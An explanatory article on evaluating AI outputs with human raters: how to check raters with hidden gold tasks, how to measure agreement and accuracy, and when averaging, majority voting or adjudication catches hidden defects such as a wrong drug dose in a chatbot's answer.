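# Checking human raters with gold tasks and adjudicating their disagreements

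## How people rate AI outputs, and what gold tasks and adjudication are

Developers and researchers often judge an AI system by having people score its outputs. The person who scores is a rater (other fields say annotator, grader, marker or reader), and each thing to score, such as a chatbot's answer or the record of an agent's actions, is an item. Developers train models on these scores, and evaluators use them to test automated judges. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether the raters apply the intended standard and decide how to handle items they disagree on. Gold tasks are items with already settled scores, which the evaluator uses to check the raters. Adjudication means settling a disagreement by examining the item again, either through a further rater or through a discussion among the original raters. The usual alternative is aggregation, which combines the ratings by a fixed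 rule, such as taking the mean, without re-examining the item.

Suppose a chatbot answers a patient's question about a medicine, and three raters score the answer for safety on a scale from 1 (could cause serious harm) to 5 (safe). They give it 5, 5 and 1. The answer looks sensible, but the dose is wrong, and only the third rater noticed. The mean score is 3.67, which suggests a modest flaw and matches no rater's opinion. The median and the majority score are both 5, so neither reflects the wrong dose. When someone looks up the dose, the score becomes 1. The two 5s gave no information about the dose, because those raters had not noticed a problem with it.

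Raters do sometimes disagree this widely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how safely chatbots handled conversations about suicide. Their most common disagreement, between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", made up 27.5% of 229 disagreements. The count doesn't show how many of these came from an oversight and how many from different views of good care.

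### From rubric to final label

Rating starts with a rubric, the written rules for scoring each item. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked physicians to mark 888 chatbot answers as acceptable or problematic and to rate each from 1 to 5. Their rubric defined an unsafe answer as one that could harm a patient who acted on it, with examples such as salty broth for a one-week-old baby or the acne drug isotretinoin for a pregnant woman. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) reports that making rubric wording more concrete improved agreement among raters by up to 30%. In one example, a school test's rubric first asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with two details that clearly supported the argument, and the revised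 version asked for the required concept and two supporting details.

Raters next see training examples, which are scored items that show how the rules apply. These examples test the rubric as much as the raters. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, the researchers drafted scales and anchor examples, had domain experts revise them, and then gave a pilot set to two raters who worked independently. Wherever the raters differed, the team looked for a fault in the guideline, and it repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. Getting raters to apply the rubric as intended, and checking that they still do, is called calibration (unrelated to the calibration of probabilities). Calibration doesn't always end disagreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians rating chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health moved closer together after calibration sessions but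 still disagreed.

A qualification test is a set of gold tasks that a rater must pass before scoring real items. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes how researchers used gold tasks both to admit raters and to monitor them as they labelled the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising. Raters had to reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (a measure of agreement, defined below) in a qualification round. All 14 passed, with values from 0.66 to 0.81. The researchers then mixed gold tasks into the real work at a rate of 2%, so a rater with 500 comments would see about ten. When a rater's agreement fell below the threshold, they paused that rater, went back over the ambiguous cases and required the rater to requalify. They also reviewed the affected batches and relabelled comments where necessary.

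Evaluators usually hide gold tasks among the real items, because a rater who can spot the test may take special care only on that item. The check can be as small as one question. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) gave each survey participant a control question along with ten real ones, and dropped the six of 86 who failed it.

Gold tasks show how well a rater works in general, but not whether a generally good rater missed the dose in one particular answer. Catching that requires overlapping ratings, in which a second person scores the same item without seeing the first score. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, a safety benchmark for medical AI, collected 12,747 expert ratings of 4,249 possible clinical actions, or three for each. Draelos and colleagues had capacity for only one physician per question. If the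 answer with the wrong dose had gone to only one of its three raters, picked at random, there would have been a two in three chance of recording a score of 5, with no disagreement to show that something was wrong.

Once raters have submitted their overlapping ratings, the evaluator resolves the disagreements and records a final label. In the Bangladesh project, the record for a disputed comment included the two original labels and the raters' stated confidence alongside the final decision. Keeping this information takes little effort and lets later users find every label that was once in doubt.

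### Who settles the gold scores

In practice, the score on a gold task comes from people, who could themselves be wrong. Commonly, two or more experts score the item separately and then work through their differences. *Thomson* (2026), which includes a template for collecting expert labels to validate automated judges, emphasizes the order of the steps: experts score independently before any discussion, and after the full round they reconcile selected items only. If the experts talk first, their later agreement is weak evidence, because one may have persuaded the other.

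Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed this pattern in *Who Annotates in NLP?* when they built a gold set for a survey of how research papers report human rating. Two people independently filled in a record for each rating task described in a paper. They then discussed their differences, and a third person decided any they could not resolve. The set covers 72 tasks from 41 papers and cost about €6,300 in staff time, close to €90 a task. The team started with 61 papers but dropped those where the number of rating tasks remained unclear even after a third opinion, and some whose structure was too complex. Dropping such papers is reasonable, but it skews a gold set towards easier items, and a rater who does well on those may do worse on the rest.

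### Ways to resolve a disagreement

The mean adds up the ratings and divides by their number. It uses every rating and suits cases where raters' errors scatter above and below the right score. With ratings of 5, 5 and 1, however, it dilutes the one rating that was based on the relevant fact. A majority vote takes the score that more than half of the raters chose. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), for example, used the verdict of at least two out of three physicians as the reference for each item. The median is the middle value when the ratings are put in order. Here it gives the same result as a majority vote, because after two 5s the third rating cannot change it, whatever the third rater found.

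Some evaluators keep the most severe score instead. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians judged how much harm various wrong medical decisions could do, and the researchers used the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed. This rule produces the right score in the dose example without further work. But it also lets a single rater who mistakes a correct dose for a wrong one lower a safe answer's score to 1, and adding raters makes such a mistake more likely.

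All these rules use only the scores, whereas adjudication requires someone to look at the item again. One way is to send it to an additional senior rater, who would be the fourth in the dose example. The Bangladesh project did this for every comment on which its two raters differed, and passed difficult cases on to a small panel. The other way is for the original raters to discuss the item until they agree. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of interruptions in conversations with clinical AI, two raters gave the same verdict on 55 of 60 trials in one part of the study and settled the other five by discussion. Those five centered on how strictly to apply the criteria for escalation, so the raters were partly deciding what their rubric meant. In the dose example, discussion would correct the error if the third rater showed the other two the right figure, but it would fail if two confident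 colleagues persuaded the third rater to agree with them.

Neither aggregating ratings nor adjudicating disputed items helps when every rater makes the same mistake. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about panels of LLM judges, which are language models that score outputs in place of people. Some items also have several defensible scores. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* from the ratings of three psychiatrists, who disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies.

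Published papers rarely describe any of these methods. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating tasks from computational linguistics papers. For 2022 to 2025, about 76% of the tasks had no stated method for resolving disagreements on individual items. Majority vote accounted for 12%, discussion for 5.5%, an expert's decision for 2.2% and a third rater for 1.4%. The 76% somewhat overstates how often teams neglected to resolve disagreements, because it includes simple averaging and tasks with one rater per item, and because some teams may have adjudicated without reporting it.

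### Agreement among raters and agreement with the truth

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It flatters them when one score is much commoner than the others. Take two raters who label 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater A: safe | 4 | 91 | 95 |
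| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers, so raw agreement is 92%. But each rater says "safe" 95% of the time, and two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would still agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Both raters would say "unsafe" by chance in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases and "safe" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so $p_e$ = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It is this low because, as the table shows, both raters said "unsafe" for only one of the nine answers that at least one of them rated "unsafe".

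The two raters in *When Patients Cut In* had almost the same raw agreement, 55 of 60 or 91.7%, and a kappa of 0.83. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 51%, which is low because the raters' verdicts split nearly evenly. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of raters, with items that only some of them scored, and with scales on which 5 against 1 is a worse disagreement than 5 against 4. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

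Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to use such chance-corrected measures instead of percentages. But these measures are hard to interpret when scores are very lopsided. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a case in which raters of AI-extracted legal reasoning gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet had a kappa of −0.11. Safety data are often lopsided too, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Reporting both kinds of measure seems better, ideally with the full table of counts.

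All of these figures compare raters with each other, whereas accuracy compares them with a reference standard, the scores that evaluators treat as correct. Raters can therefore agree perfectly and all be wrong. If the third rater had also missed the dose, all three would have given a score of 5, which was wrong by four points. Kraus and Kroll retell how a research team classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting its raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. One remedy, which *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes for education research, is to compare each rater with expert labels instead of with the other raters.

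*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) describes a large-scale case similar to the dose example. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section, for factual errors. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time, yet alpha was 0.15, because when they agreed, it was nearly always that a section contained no error. Cecil and Freedman then ran an LLM judge over the same sections, and sent those on which the raters disagreed with each other or with the judge to medical experts and fact-checkers. Judged against the resulting labels, an individual rater had caught only about a fifth of the errors. The adjudicators could read the earlier comments on each section, which may have swayed them, but the medical experts had marked an error in 65% of their judgments before they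 saw any comments.

The choice of reference standard also greatly affected the LLM judge's score. When Cecil and Freedman counted only the sections on which all the first raters agreed, 2% of the judge's alarms were correct. After medical experts ruled on the disputed sections, the figure was 90%. The judge's own alarms had helped select the sections for review, which gave it an advantage, but fresh runs without that advantage still scored between 81% and 83%. When two medical experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.05 in a pool where most sections contained an error. Cecil and Freedman advise against treating any single ruling as the truth.

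## The mathematics of checking raters with gold tasks

### What a gold score estimates

A gold score is the share of gold tasks on which a rater gives the settled score. If a rater gets $c$ of $n$ gold tasks right, then $\hat w = c/n$ estimates $w$, the probability that this rater scores an item correctly. *Cheaper and Better* (Li and Liu, 2015) uses this estimate to choose raters. If the gold tasks resemble the real items, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average $w$ over many repeated tests. On a single test, it can be far from $w$ by luck.

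Suppose a rater gets 18 of 20 gold tasks right, or 90%. The simplest 95% interval takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids such impossible values. It keeps every true accuracy $\theta$ that satisfies

$$(\hat w - \theta)^2 \le 1.96^2 \times \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}$$

The standard error on the right uses the candidate accuracy $\theta$ instead of the observed score. Solving the inequality gives the Wilson interval, which here is about 70% to 97%. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 10 points on 20 tasks, so a score of 90% would be lucky but possible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the Wilson interval contains the true value more reliably than the simple one, particularly in small samples. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes the Wilson interval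 as a compromise between the simple interval, which is too narrow when samples are small, and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which is often too wide (here 68% to 99%).

Many projects use fewer than 20 gold tasks. With ten, as in the example from the Bangladesh sentiment project, nine right answers give an interval of 60% to 98% for the rater's accuracy. The margin of error shrinks slowly as more items are checked. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated it for a batch of 1,000 labels of which 5% are wrong. Checking 100 labels gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the error rate itself, and checking 200 reduces it only to 2.75.

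The score also depends on the mix of gold tasks. Suppose 15 of the 20 are safe answers and five contain a dangerous error. A rater who misses two of those errors and gets everything else right scores 18 of 20, the same 90%, but marks 40% of the dangerous answers as safe. Separate scores for safe and unsafe gold tasks therefore make sense for safety ratings. But three right out of five gives an interval of 23% to 88%, so the evaluator needs far more unsafe gold tasks than a random sample of items would supply.

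Li and Liu take this uncertainty into account when they rank raters. They estimate the variance of the gold score as $c(n-c)/(n^2(n-1))$ and subtract a multiple of it from each rater's ranking score. With two possible labels, a rater with 32 of 40 right gets a ranking score of 0.34, while one with 8 of 10 right gets 0.29, although both have a gold score of 80%. In their simulations with 31 raters and 1,000 items, this discount made the final labels slightly more accurate. Results also improved as they raised the number of gold tasks from 3 to 45. However, a rater with three right out of three has an estimated variance of zero and so gets no discount, even though the Wilson interval for that rater starts at 44%.

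### Setting a pass mark

One school testing programme admitted raters who got 7 of 10 gold tasks right, and allowed two attempts. A rater with accuracy $w$ passes a single attempt with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{x=7}^{10} \binom{10}{x} w^x (1-w)^{10-x}$$

For a rater who is right 60% of the time, the four terms are 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, which add up to 0.382. If the second attempt uses fresh gold tasks and the rater has not improved in between, the rater fails both attempts with probability 0.618² = 0.382, and so is admitted about 62% of the time. A rater who is right 85% of the time passes a single attempt about 95% of the time. The second attempt therefore helps weak raters much more than good ones, who rarely need it. If applicants were split evenly between these two kinds, weak raters would make up 38% of those admitted.

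An evaluator can choose such a rule with acceptance sampling, a method Klie and colleagues borrow from industrial quality control. The evaluator sets an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the tolerable risk of a wrong decision at each, then finds the smallest sample that meets both risk limits. Klie and colleagues use the method to accept or reject batches of labels, but the same search works for a qualification test. Suppose the 85% rater should fail at most 5% of the time and the 60% rater should pass at most 10% of the time. If raters get one attempt, the smallest test that meets both limits has 27 gold tasks and a pass mark of 20.

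| Rule | 60% rater passes | 85% rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10, one attempt | 38% | 95% |
| 7 of 10, two attempts | 62% | over 99% |
| 20 of 27, one attempt | 10% | 96% |
| 28 of 40, one attempt | 13% | over 99% |

A sequential test can save some of this work. The evaluator checks items one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset of names marked in text, in which 6.4% of sentences contain an error. Under rules designed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%, a fixed sample required 585 sentences and the sequential test about 92. The saving was smaller on a set of film reviews with 2% errors, which is between the two limits. There, the best sequential test needed 462 items, compared with 682 for the fixed sample. Similarly, a qualification test could dismiss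 a very poor rater or admit a very good one after a few gold tasks, while raters near the borderline would need the most tasks.

### How many gold tasks to use for correcting bias

An evaluator who knows that a rater always scores half a point too high can subtract the half point and keep the rater. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many gold tasks this kind of correction needs. They considered numerical estimates, such as prices, and assumed that rater $j$'s answer on item $i$ is

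$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + b_j + \xi_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the true value, $b_j$ is the rater's constant bias, and $\xi_{ij}$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

Their two-stage estimator first uses the gold tasks alone. For each rater, it averages the differences between the rater's answers and the known values on $k$ gold tasks, which gives an estimated bias $\hat b_j$. It then subtracts this bias from the rater's answers on real items and averages the corrected answers of the $r$ raters who saw each item. Every corrected answer carries two errors, the noise on that item, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the error in the estimated bias, with variance $\sigma^2/k$. Averaging over $r$ raters gives an expected squared error of

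$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

More gold tasks shrink the second factor but leave fewer answers for real items. If each rater can answer $\ell$ items in total, only $\ell - k$ of them are real, so $r$ is proportional to $\ell - k$. The best $k$ therefore minimizes $(1 + 1/k)/(\ell - k)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $k^2 + 2k = \ell$, or $k = \sqrt{\ell + 1} - 1$, which is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$ for large $\ell$.

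For $\ell = 100$ the rule of thumb suggests 10 gold tasks and the exact whole-number optimum is 9. The choice hardly matters within a wide range:

| Gold tasks ($k$) | Real items | Squared error relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 95 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 91 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.67 |

At the optimum, nine of the 100 answers go to gold tasks, and the remaining error in the estimated biases reduces accuracy as much as losing about nine more answers would. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, the evaluator has more to estimate, and the optimum rises to about $\sqrt{3\ell}$ gold tasks. For $\ell = 100$, the more exact formula gives 15.

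A joint estimator needs fewer gold tasks because it also uses the raters' answers to real items. If one rater's answers are consistently two points above another's on the items they share, their biases must differ by about two points, whatever the true values are. (Dawid and Skene's method for categories uses agreement in a similar way and can run without any gold tasks.) The shared items can't reveal a bias common to all raters, because raising every true value by one point and lowering every bias by one point would leave the data unchanged. Gold tasks make it possible to estimate this common shift, and all the raters' gold answers contribute to the estimate. With as many raters as items and random assignment, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that the optimal number of gold tasks per rater is about $\ell/\sqrt{n_t}$, where $n_t$ is the number of real items. For $\ell = 100$ and 2,500 items,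 that is two gold tasks per rater.

The joint estimator needs few gold tasks only when its model of the raters is right. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated raters with different noise levels and with biases that were positive on average, then analyzed the answers with a model that assumed no bias. The joint estimator then needed almost half of all answers to be on gold tasks, and did worse than the two-stage estimator. A model that assumes no bias treats a shared overestimate as the truth, so it gives more weight to the raters who agree with that overestimate. The two-stage estimator compares raters only with known values. It also treated bias as noise, but heavily biased raters looked unreliable on the gold tasks and so got less weight.

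Real raters can share a bias of this sort. When 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household goods, all of them tended to guess too low. The best number of gold tasks for this dataset was higher than the theory predicted, although using the predicted number reduced accuracy only slightly. In a second dataset, 386 people forecast the margins of American football games. They had no common bias, and the theory's predictions matched the results well.

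The square-root rule corrects bias in numerical estimates, and using it to certify raters would be a mistake. It would give a rater with 100 items about ten gold tasks, and the 7-out-of-10 test above shows how often a weak rater passes a test that short. The number of tasks needed for certification depends on how much good and bad raters differ and on the risks the evaluator accepts, not on how many items the rater will score afterwards. A bias correction also doesn't help with a rater who overlooks wrong doses, because subtracting a constant from every score would not show which answers contain them.

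### Raters who adjust their effort to the check

All these calculations treat a rater's accuracy as fixed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that raters choose how carefully to work once they know how the company will check them. The company can't observe effort directly, so it estimates effort from $n$ gold tasks and pays a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark $\tau$. The rater weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort required.

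If a rater's accuracy stays fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck shrinks exponentially as gold tasks are added. With a pass mark of 70%, a rater who is 85% accurate fails 5% of the time on 10 gold tasks and 0.4% of the time on 40. But as the check becomes more precise, a rater can work a little less carefully, with accuracy closer to the pass mark, and still be almost certain to pass.

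Liu, Cai and colleagues show how close in a simple case, where each gold task yields a quality score that varies around the rater's effort $\theta$ with variance 1. The rater adds effort until the last bit raises the expected bonus by exactly what it costs:

$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2} = E'(\theta)$$

Here $W$ is the bonus and $E'(\theta)$ the cost of slightly more effort. The left side is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and it gets taller and narrower as $n$ grows, so extra effort pays only near the mark. Solving for the rater's safety margin gives approximately

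$$\theta - \tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

The estimated effort has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, so the rater stays about $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors above the mark, a number that grows extremely slowly. The chance that a normal variable falls that far below its mean is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, and the variance of the pass decision shrinks at the same rate. Going from 10 to 40 gold tasks would then cut a 5% failure rate to about 2%, compared with 0.4% for the rater with fixed effort. The 2% is a rough illustration, because the rate is exact only for large $n$. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove the same rate for a broad class of estimates, and also prove that no pass-or-fail rule aimed at the desired level of effort can guarantee a faster rate.

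On this theory, a company that wants 85% accuracy shouldn't set the mark at 70% and expect raters to stay well above it. It could also pay in proportion to the gold score instead of giving one fixed bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the company's loss from not observing effort then shrinks at the faster rate of $1/n$, the best any payment scheme can achieve. Liu, Cai and colleagues object that proportional pay gives the company less control over how much effort a rater puts in.

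Real raters may not behave like this, because the model assumes that they know the rule and can adjust their effort precisely. A newcomer facing ten hidden gold tasks can do neither very well. The model fits better where people work for months under the same bonus scheme and talk to each other about it.

### Choosing gold tasks

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their model that gold tasks should look like ordinary items and have answers that are certain. They then tried out the model with workers on Prolific.

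Liu, Wang and colleagues provide a formula that shows why certainty matters. Their raters choose the better of two chatbot answers, working carefully on a share $\eta$ of items and guessing on the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert who sets the gold score does. The rater then matches the expert with probability

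$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

On a clear item, where both probabilities are 0.95, a careful rater matches the expert 90.5% of the time and a guesser 50%. On a close call, where both are 0.6, the rates are 52% and 50%, so the gold task barely distinguishes the two raters. The number of tasks needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of the gap between these rates, so close calls would require about 400 times as many tasks as clear items. On three of four real preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that an evaluator would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell careful from careless work, even with an ideal test. They point out that a company with enough expert time for this could have the experts do the rating instead.

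An alternative to gold tasks is to show a rater the same item twice and count how often the two answers match. This requires no gold score and doesn't penalize raters for differences in taste. It detects guessing, but not errors that a rater repeats, such as overlooking a wrong dose both times.

The model assumes that raters put the same effort into gold tasks as into real items. This assumption fails if they can spot the gold tasks. Raters can still spot well-hidden gold tasks if there are too few of them. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) warn in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* that when a large batch contains only a small number of gold tasks, workers can identify them collectively. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold tasks.

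To find that many, they suggest using a reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people prefer. It selects the items with its most confident predictions, and human experts can then check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. But the clearest tenth of the items isn't a typical sample, so this procedure meets the first requirement partly by compromising the second.

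Data from Microsoft suggest that the sacrifice is large. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, analyzed 250,000 answers by 3,000 raters on the company's internal rating platform. They sorted raters into nine groups by accuracy and items into nine groups by difficulty, and compared each group's error rate with that of the best raters:

| Extra errors compared with the best group | Middle group of raters | Worst group of raters |
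|---|---|---|
| Easiest items | 1 point | 4 points |
| Items of middling difficulty | 12 points | 36 points |
| Hardest items | 29 points | 50 points |

So mediocre raters score almost as well as excellent ones on the easiest items. If the best raters got 99% of these items right, the worst would get 95%, and would answer 20 such gold tasks without a mistake 36% of the time. The table probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because Abraham and colleagues took the majority answer as correct and used the same answers to form the groups. Still, gold tasks that everyone finds easy can catch people who aren't reading and very little else. Hettiachchi and colleagues advise that a qualification test should cover the different kinds of question in the real work and be too hard to pass without fully understanding the instructions.

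The solution is to separate two kinds of difficulty. Some items are hard because reasonable people differ on them, and these make poor gold tasks. Others are hard because the decisive fact is easy to miss, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer. These make the best gold tasks, because once someone has looked up the dose, the right score is certain, however many raters overlooked it. An evaluator who selects by rater agreement or by a model's confidence will tend to leave these items out, so someone has to find them by checking facts or create them by putting a known error into a good answer.

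### When the gold score is wrong

Suppose each item has two possible scores, a rater is right with probability $a$, and the gold score is right with probability $g$. If their mistakes are independent, the rater matches the gold score when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a_{\text{measured}} = ag + (1-a)(1-g) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(g - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This has the same form as the agreement formula above, and it pulls every rater's measured accuracy towards 50%. If 10% of gold scores are wrong, a perfect rater appears 90% accurate, a rater with 85% accuracy appears 78% accurate, and one with 60% accuracy appears 58% accurate. The gap between the last two shrinks from 25 points to 20. On the test with 7 out of 10 and one attempt, the 85% rater's chance of passing falls from 95% to 84%, while the 60% rater's falls only from 38% to 33%, so faulty gold scores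 mainly exclude good raters. Adding more gold tasks of the same quality only narrows the interval around the wrong value. An evaluator who knows $g$ can solve the formula for $a$, but in practice $g$ is rarely known.

Mistakes in the gold scores may also not be independent of the raters' mistakes, because the experts who set gold scores can overlook the same things as raters. Shared errors push measured accuracy up. If a rater and the gold scores are both wrong on the same 10% of items, the rater's measured accuracy is 100%; with independent mistakes, it would be 82%. If the expert missed the wrong dose and settled on a gold score of 5, the two raters who also missed it pass that gold task, while the one who looked up the dose fails. When a rater who is usually accurate fails a gold task, the evaluator should therefore re-examine the gold score before blaming the rater.

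## The mathematics of averaging, voting and adjudicating

### What averaging removes

Mistakes that a rater shares with the gold scores distort the check on that rater. Mistakes that raters share with each other limit what an evaluator can gain by combining their scores. To see by how much, suppose that rater $j$ gives item $i$ the score

$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + b + s_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the correct score, and $b$ is a bias that all raters have on all items, such as general leniency. The error $s_i$ is shared by all raters on item $i$, perhaps because a wrong answer sounds authoritative, and $e_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s individual error on that item. Both errors have mean zero, and they are independent of each other. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of their sum and $\rho$ the share of it that comes from $s_i$. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item,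 excluding the bias $b$.

The mean of $n$ scores is off by $b + s_i$ plus the average of the $n$ slips. The slips partly cancel, which leaves a variance of $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$, but $b$ and $s_i$ are the same in every score and survive in full. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

With $b = 0$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the expected squared error is 1 for one rater, 0.53 for three, 0.37 for ten and 0.30 for infinitely many. The second and third raters remove more error than all later raters together. A shared bias of half a point would add 0.25 to each of these figures. The evaluator can use gold tasks to subtract such a bias, but the error $s_i$ differs from item to item, so someone has to look at item $i$ again to find it.

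The same formula gives the number of independent raters who would be worth as much as $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, three raters are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent judges a panel of LLM judges is equivalent to. Nine models from seven developers, released in 2024 and 2025, decided for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were compared with the majority label from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Five of them were equivalent to 2.0. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the figure, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Using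 models from different developers helped little, because their errors were almost as correlated (0.39) as those of models from the same developer (0.44).

Human panels did better, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three datasets. The comparison is biased in their favor, though, because Kohli treated the human majority as correct, so a mistake that most people made didn't count as one.

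Adjudication can make a numerical score less accurate. If an evaluator replaces the mean of three ordinary raters' scores with the score of a fourth ordinary rater, the expected squared error rises from 0.53 to 1. Averaging in the fourth score would instead lower it to 0.475. Replacing the mean with an adjudicator's score helps only if the adjudicator's own expected squared error is below 0.53, and even then a weighted average of the two may be more accurate.

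Disagreement may also be a poor guide to which items need a second look. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance on every item, the spread of the scores is statistically independent of the error in their mean. Three raters who all give about 3 are then no closer to the truth, on average, than three who give 2, 3 and 4. Adjudicating the widest disagreements would be no better than adjudicating items at random, which may partly explain why adjudication helped little in some trials with essays. Disagreement is informative when errors vary more on some items than on others, or when one rater has noticed a fact that the others missed.

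### Votes on a hidden defect

A wrong dose is a fact of this kind. Each rater either notices it or doesn't, and the errors look nothing like a normal curve. Suppose each of three raters independently spots a defect with probability $p$. A majority flags it when all three spot it or exactly two do:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ this gives 90%, so the vote improves on any single rater. With $p = 0.4$ it gives 35%, which is worse than one rater alone. Adding raters widens the gap:

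| Chance that one rater spots the defect | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The upper row illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that the majority of a group of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not. This condition can easily fail when defects are hidden. Cecil and Freedman's individual raters caught only about a fifth of the errors in medical answers, and with $p = 0.2$ a majority of three would catch 10%.

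Some platforms save money by varying the number of raters per item. Abraham and colleagues designed rules that add one rater at a time and stop once one answer has a clear enough lead. These rules suit their Microsoft data, in which items were spread almost evenly from very easy to very hard. A fixed number of raters would be too many for some of those items and too few for others. But if 60% of raters overlook a defect, such a rule will tend to stop at "no defect", and requiring a clearer lead will make that wrong answer more likely.

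### Sending split items to an adjudicator

Now suppose that the evaluator accepts unanimous verdicts and sends every split item to an adjudicator, who recognises the defect with probability $a$. The chance of catching it becomes

$$p^3 + 3p(1-p)a$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $a = 0.9$, the three raters all flag 6.4% of defects and split on 72%. The adjudicator recognises nine tenths of the split ones, which brings the total caught to about 71%, about twice what a majority vote catches. The adjudicator overlooks about 7% of all defects, and another 22% never reach the adjudicator because no rater flagged them.

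The formulas for voting and adjudicating differ only in that adjudicating has $a$ where voting has $p$. With three independent raters, adjudication therefore beats a majority vote exactly when the adjudicator is more likely to recognise the defect than a single rater is. A fourth person of the same ability, working under the same conditions, adds cost but no accuracy. An adjudicator can be more accurate without being cleverer, though. Someone who takes the time to look up the dose has a higher $a$ than a colleague who reads the answer once, and the earlier raters' comments may show where to look.

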